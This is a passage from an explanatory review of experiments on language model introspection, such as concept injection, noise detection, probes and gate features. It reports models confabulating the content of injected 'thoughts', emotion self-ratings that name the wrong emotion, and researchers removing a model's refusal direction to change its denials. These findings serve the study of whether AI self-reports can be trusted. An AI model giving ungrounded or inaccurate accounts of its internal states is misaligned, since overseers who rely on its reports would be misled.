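Evidence of self-knowledge also depends on which other model is used for comparison. In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald compared what open models stated about grammar and likely next words with the probabilities the models assigned to text. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a closely similar model, so the apparent self-knowledge came from the similarity between models. Binder and colleagues studied a different skill, so this doesn't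 overturn their result, but it means that outperforming an unrelated model isn't enough to show self-knowledge. Similarly, when models were trained as explainers, an earlier version of Llama described a later version's features as well as the later version did.

In an earlier experiment, researchers labelled sentences by where a model's activations fell along an internal direction. After being shown labelled examples, the model predicted the labels of new sentences fairly well. Singh and colleagues trained a probe to predict the labels from the input embeddings alone, which are the fixed numbers that represent each token before any layer has processed it. The probe did as well as the model or better. In a variant, they chose the direction using shuffled labels, so that it no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always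 guessing the more common label.

A second task gave the same result. In it, a model had to report how strongly it held to a known fact that the prompt contradicted. Llama 3 70B chose the correct level out of three 46 per cent of the time. A probe given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50 per cent of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48 and 57 per cent.

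### Injecting a thought

A researcher can rule out clues in the text by keeping the text fixed and changing the activations. Lindsey's method, *concept injection*, uses a vector (a list of numbers) that stands for a concept such as bread. He obtained the vector by the same subtraction that the J-space researchers used. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. On some trials, he added the bread vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer.

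A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, claimed to detect an injected concept before mentioning it, and then named it correctly. If the model had mentioned the concept first, it might only have noticed that it kept writing about bread. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one.

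Most injections therefore went unreported, even at the best setting. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but said the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. The wording of the question also affected the results. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just two of 50 responses suggested introspection.

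Naming the concept is weaker evidence than detecting it. An injected bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model detects the injection, which researchers call *causal bypassing*. The vector might also have led the model to claim detection because doing so let it talk about bread. To test this second possibility, Lindsey told the model to discuss any concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still reported injections on 18 per cent of 50 trials.

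### Detecting that something changed

An injection might also push a model towards "yes" whatever the question. Lindsey found no such push in Opus 4.1 when he asked unrelated questions whose answer is no. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that this push explained all of the apparent detection in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. With a strong injection at the first layer, the model seemed to tell altered sentences from unaltered ones 97.3 per cent of the time. But the injection had raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 points, and it raised it by nearly the same amount, 3.22 points, on unrelated questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

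A general push towards "yes" can't help a model that has to say *where* the change was. Several groups therefore altered one item in a list and asked which one:

- Hahami and colleagues injected concepts into one of ten sentences.
- Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, disturbed one of two sentences without using any concept. They either set random activations to zero, which is known as dropout, or added random numbers.
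- Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten tokens and also allowed the answer "none".
- Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered one of nine sentences, using concepts on half the trials and random directions on the other half.

| Experiment | Model | Correct | Guessing |
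|---|---|---|---|
| Hahami and colleagues, ten sentences | Llama 3.1 8B | up to 88% | 10% |
| Fornasiere and colleagues, two sentences | most of eight open models | up to 100% | 50% |
| Zou and colleagues, ten tokens | Gemma 3 12B | 66% on average | 10% |
| Rubin and colleagues, nine sentences | OLMo 3 32B | 90% | 11% |

Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, which makes their result look stronger. Even so, models can clearly use information about changes inside them that is not in the text. Llama 3.1 8B did this even though its yes-or-no answers were uninformative, so a model that does badly on one question may still have access to its internal states.

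The noise experiment also avoids causal bypassing, because random noise has no content to leak into the answer. When Fornasiere and colleagues showed the models a single sentence and asked whether anything had disturbed it, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6 per cent of the time when nothing had. At the highest strengths tested, most models answered "yes" at least 66 per cent of the time for dropout and at least 95.9 per cent for noise. These strengths were below the level at which the models began to fail easy comprehension questions.

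Two Qwen models could also, to some degree, identify the kind of disturbance without any examples. Qwen3-32B strongly favoured the word "dropout", which makes its answers hard to judge. But when the researchers offered the synonyms "masking" and "jitter", it correctly chose "jitter" for added noise up to 86.7 per cent of the time. None of 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "X" and "Y", gave the same pattern. The researchers cannot fully explain how the model connects a disturbance it has never encountered with the right word.

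### An alarm or a self-observation?

Singh and colleagues think these successes may come from a general sensitivity to anything odd. To test this, they added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but they did not change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had given almost no false alarms on normal trials, but they often reported an injected thought on the added trials. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

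This test is stricter than it looks, because the instruction does put the concept into the model's activations through the text. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could represent its own states well and still be unable to identify their source. Their more basic objection is that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold, and the report would be accurate and grounded without any self-observation. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change *is* introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the state into words.

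That disagreement is partly about the meaning of a word. For self-explanation, it matters more that even a perfectly reliable report of an internal state can reveal nothing about what caused that state.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that some models' reports do not even show whether their internals have been altered. He made over 78,000 measurements on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, altering one internal part at a time, such as an attention head or a sparse autoencoder feature. He scored the reports by the chance that they make an altered run look more altered than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. In the main set of 11,216 paired trials, the models scored 0.5007.

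The activations contained information about the change, since a probe on the same activations detected it 95.8 per cent of the time in one model and 75 per cent in another. A model trained to make this kind of report correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer on every scorable trial, but it expressed less confidence in that answer on the runs Ferrara had altered, enough to score 0.647. He concludes that the failure occurs in translating the internal state into words.

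Success depends heavily on the kind of change and where it happens, so Ferrara's result and the table above need not contradict each other. In Rubin and colleagues' study, OLMo 3 32B found the altered sentence 89.6 per cent of the time when the change was at the first layer, but 37.7 per cent when a change of the same relative strength was six layers later. Ferrara's models were also mostly smaller, and altering a single part gives a model less evidence of a change than adding noise at every layer. His finding is strong evidence about the changes he made, but less so about what those models could report under other conditions.

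Rubin and colleagues also tested how hard it is to locate an injected change. They compared OLMo's answers with those of a probe at different points in its training. After 8.4 billion tokens, a small fraction of the full training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time and the model 11.1 per cent, which is chance. The model caught up much later. Before any training, the probe was already right 37.2 per cent of the time. The architecture therefore carries forward a trace of the change even without training. A model can report the change's location once it learns to use this easy clue, even if it can't inspect anything subtler.

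### Naming what changed

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeats Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models, with 821 concepts, and finds a wide gap between detecting and naming. The table gives the rates at each model's best layer, excluding incoherent answers.

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
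|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it named "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Instead they named common, concrete and pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is, much as people do in Nisbett and Wilson's account.

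Further experiments support this. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but with injections at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. With injections at one layer, right guesses also came later in the answer, after about 43 words, compared with about 12 for wrong ones. This is what one would expect if the continuing injection eventually pushed the model into saying the word.

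Their controls also weaken some of the detection results. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report that *another* model had received a thought as that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it still said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At the better layers, Qwen detected injected thoughts more often than it made any of these false claims, so the detection results still need explaining, but a high rate at one layer means little without such controls.

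*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that a model can name a concept injected into it. They injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model detected 0.3 per cent of the injections. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The information its guesses among nine concepts carried about the right one also rose, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits out of a possible 3.17. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection can make the model more likely to name the injected concept without the model recognising anything.

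### How a "no" becomes a "yes"

If a threshold alarm could produce the same answers as self-observation, researchers have to look at the mechanism. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used transcoders to trace it in Gemma 3 27B and found *gate* features that push the model towards answering "No". The gates are most active when nothing has been injected, and their activity falls when an injection pushes the activations far enough in either of two opposite directions. Hundreds of thousands of upstream *evidence carriers* each respond weakly to some kinds of injection and suppress the gates. Some are specific to a subject, such as geology, and others respond to interjections and abrupt changes of topic.

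To test this account, the researchers injected concepts but restored the gates to their normal activity. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. They also started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, so the model only had to name the concept. It named the right one 57.7 per cent of the time with the gates suppressed and 46.2 per cent with them restored. Detecting a concept and naming it therefore depend mostly on different parts of the network.

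Before the later stages of training, Gemma reported an injection about as often when there was none (42.3 per cent of the time) as when there was one. OLMo's makers have published versions from each stage of training, and its false alarms stopped only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. OLMo can locate a change well before that stage, so it seems to learn where a change is before it learns when to answer "no".

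Training can also make a model deny too much. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Adding a small set of numbers trained for this purpose raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. So a model's denial that anything is happening inside it is poor evidence that it cannot access its internal states.

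Macar and colleagues found that attention mattered little, but Zou and colleagues found attention components called heads that controlled both parts of the answer. A group of 32 *gate heads* influenced whether a model reported any change, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one token and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another, the model usually named the second token. When they returned the gate heads to normal, it tended to answer "none", even though the router heads' outputs still encoded the location.

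The difference probably comes from the tasks. In Zou and colleagues' test, the altered token comes well before the answer, so attention has to carry the evidence forward to the answer. In Lindsey's design, the injection continues while the model answers, so the evidence is already present at those tokens.

### From disturbances to reasons

A model that detects and names an injection has not explained why it gave an answer. The best evidence on explanation comes from the models that learned to make choices for invented characters and then reported the preferences behind those choices, in some cases through a shared mechanism. Atkinson and colleagues also tested two sizes of Gemma 4, and only the larger, with 31 billion parameters, gave highly accurate reports. Like Qwen, it stored the preferences in its earlier layers.

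Most Qwen models also described their preferences better than chance before learning any of the characters. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports. If so, the reports were accurate for the same reason that Nisbett and Wilson's participants were right about good grades and intelligence.

A report can also depend on an internal state and still describe the wrong one. *Don't Ask (2026)* examines models that rate their own emotional states with a number. Pushing the activations along an emotional direction moved the ratings as expected, so the ratings were in some sense grounded in internal states. But a rating was often more closely related to a probe for a different emotion than to a probe for the emotion being rated. Someone relying on the ratings could therefore tell that something had changed, but could easily misidentify the emotion.

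*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance (2026)* reports that a description worded to suggest relief changed models' accounts of themselves, although it made no difference to the task. The paper leaves open whether the accounts followed the wording and not any internal state, or whether the wording changed the state and the models reported it faithfully. In either case, the accounts did not indicate how the task was going.

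Injections are weaker evidence about ordinary reasoning than the detection rates suggest because, like the swap of a single neuron in the alarm network, they put a network into states it would not reach by itself. Rubin and colleagues' best results came from adding a vector four times as long as a typical activation. A detector for such states could catch every injection yet provide no information about a normal decision, since the reason for a normal decision isn't an anomaly.

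A defender of the injection experiments could argue that a model which can report planted states probably uses some of the same machinery to report natural ones. Lindsey's "bread" experiment gives this some support, because the model used its earlier activations to answer an ordinary question, whether it had meant what it said. But he found that the most sensitive layer for that task differed from the one for detecting injected thoughts, which suggests that the model has several narrow mechanisms rather than a general ability to look inward.

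A better test would replace one normal state with another. If an experimenter changes the count in the alarm network from 3 to 1, the network is in a state it often reaches, so it has nothing unusual to detect. A self-report would change correctly only if it depended on the count. The swaps in the J-space come close to this test. They changed which sport a model named, but naming a sport translates the state directly into a word and doesn't give a reason for anything.

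Researchers could test whether a model's explanation depends on its internal states by having it add 36 and 59. They would replace the model's internal estimate of the sum's size with one it normally makes for other numbers, leave its computation of the last digit unchanged, and ask how it reached its new answer. They would then ask a second model, given only the numbers and the answer, to explain how the first model reached it. If the first model still described carrying the 1, and the second gave the same account, the first model's explanation would not depend on how it had added the numbers.
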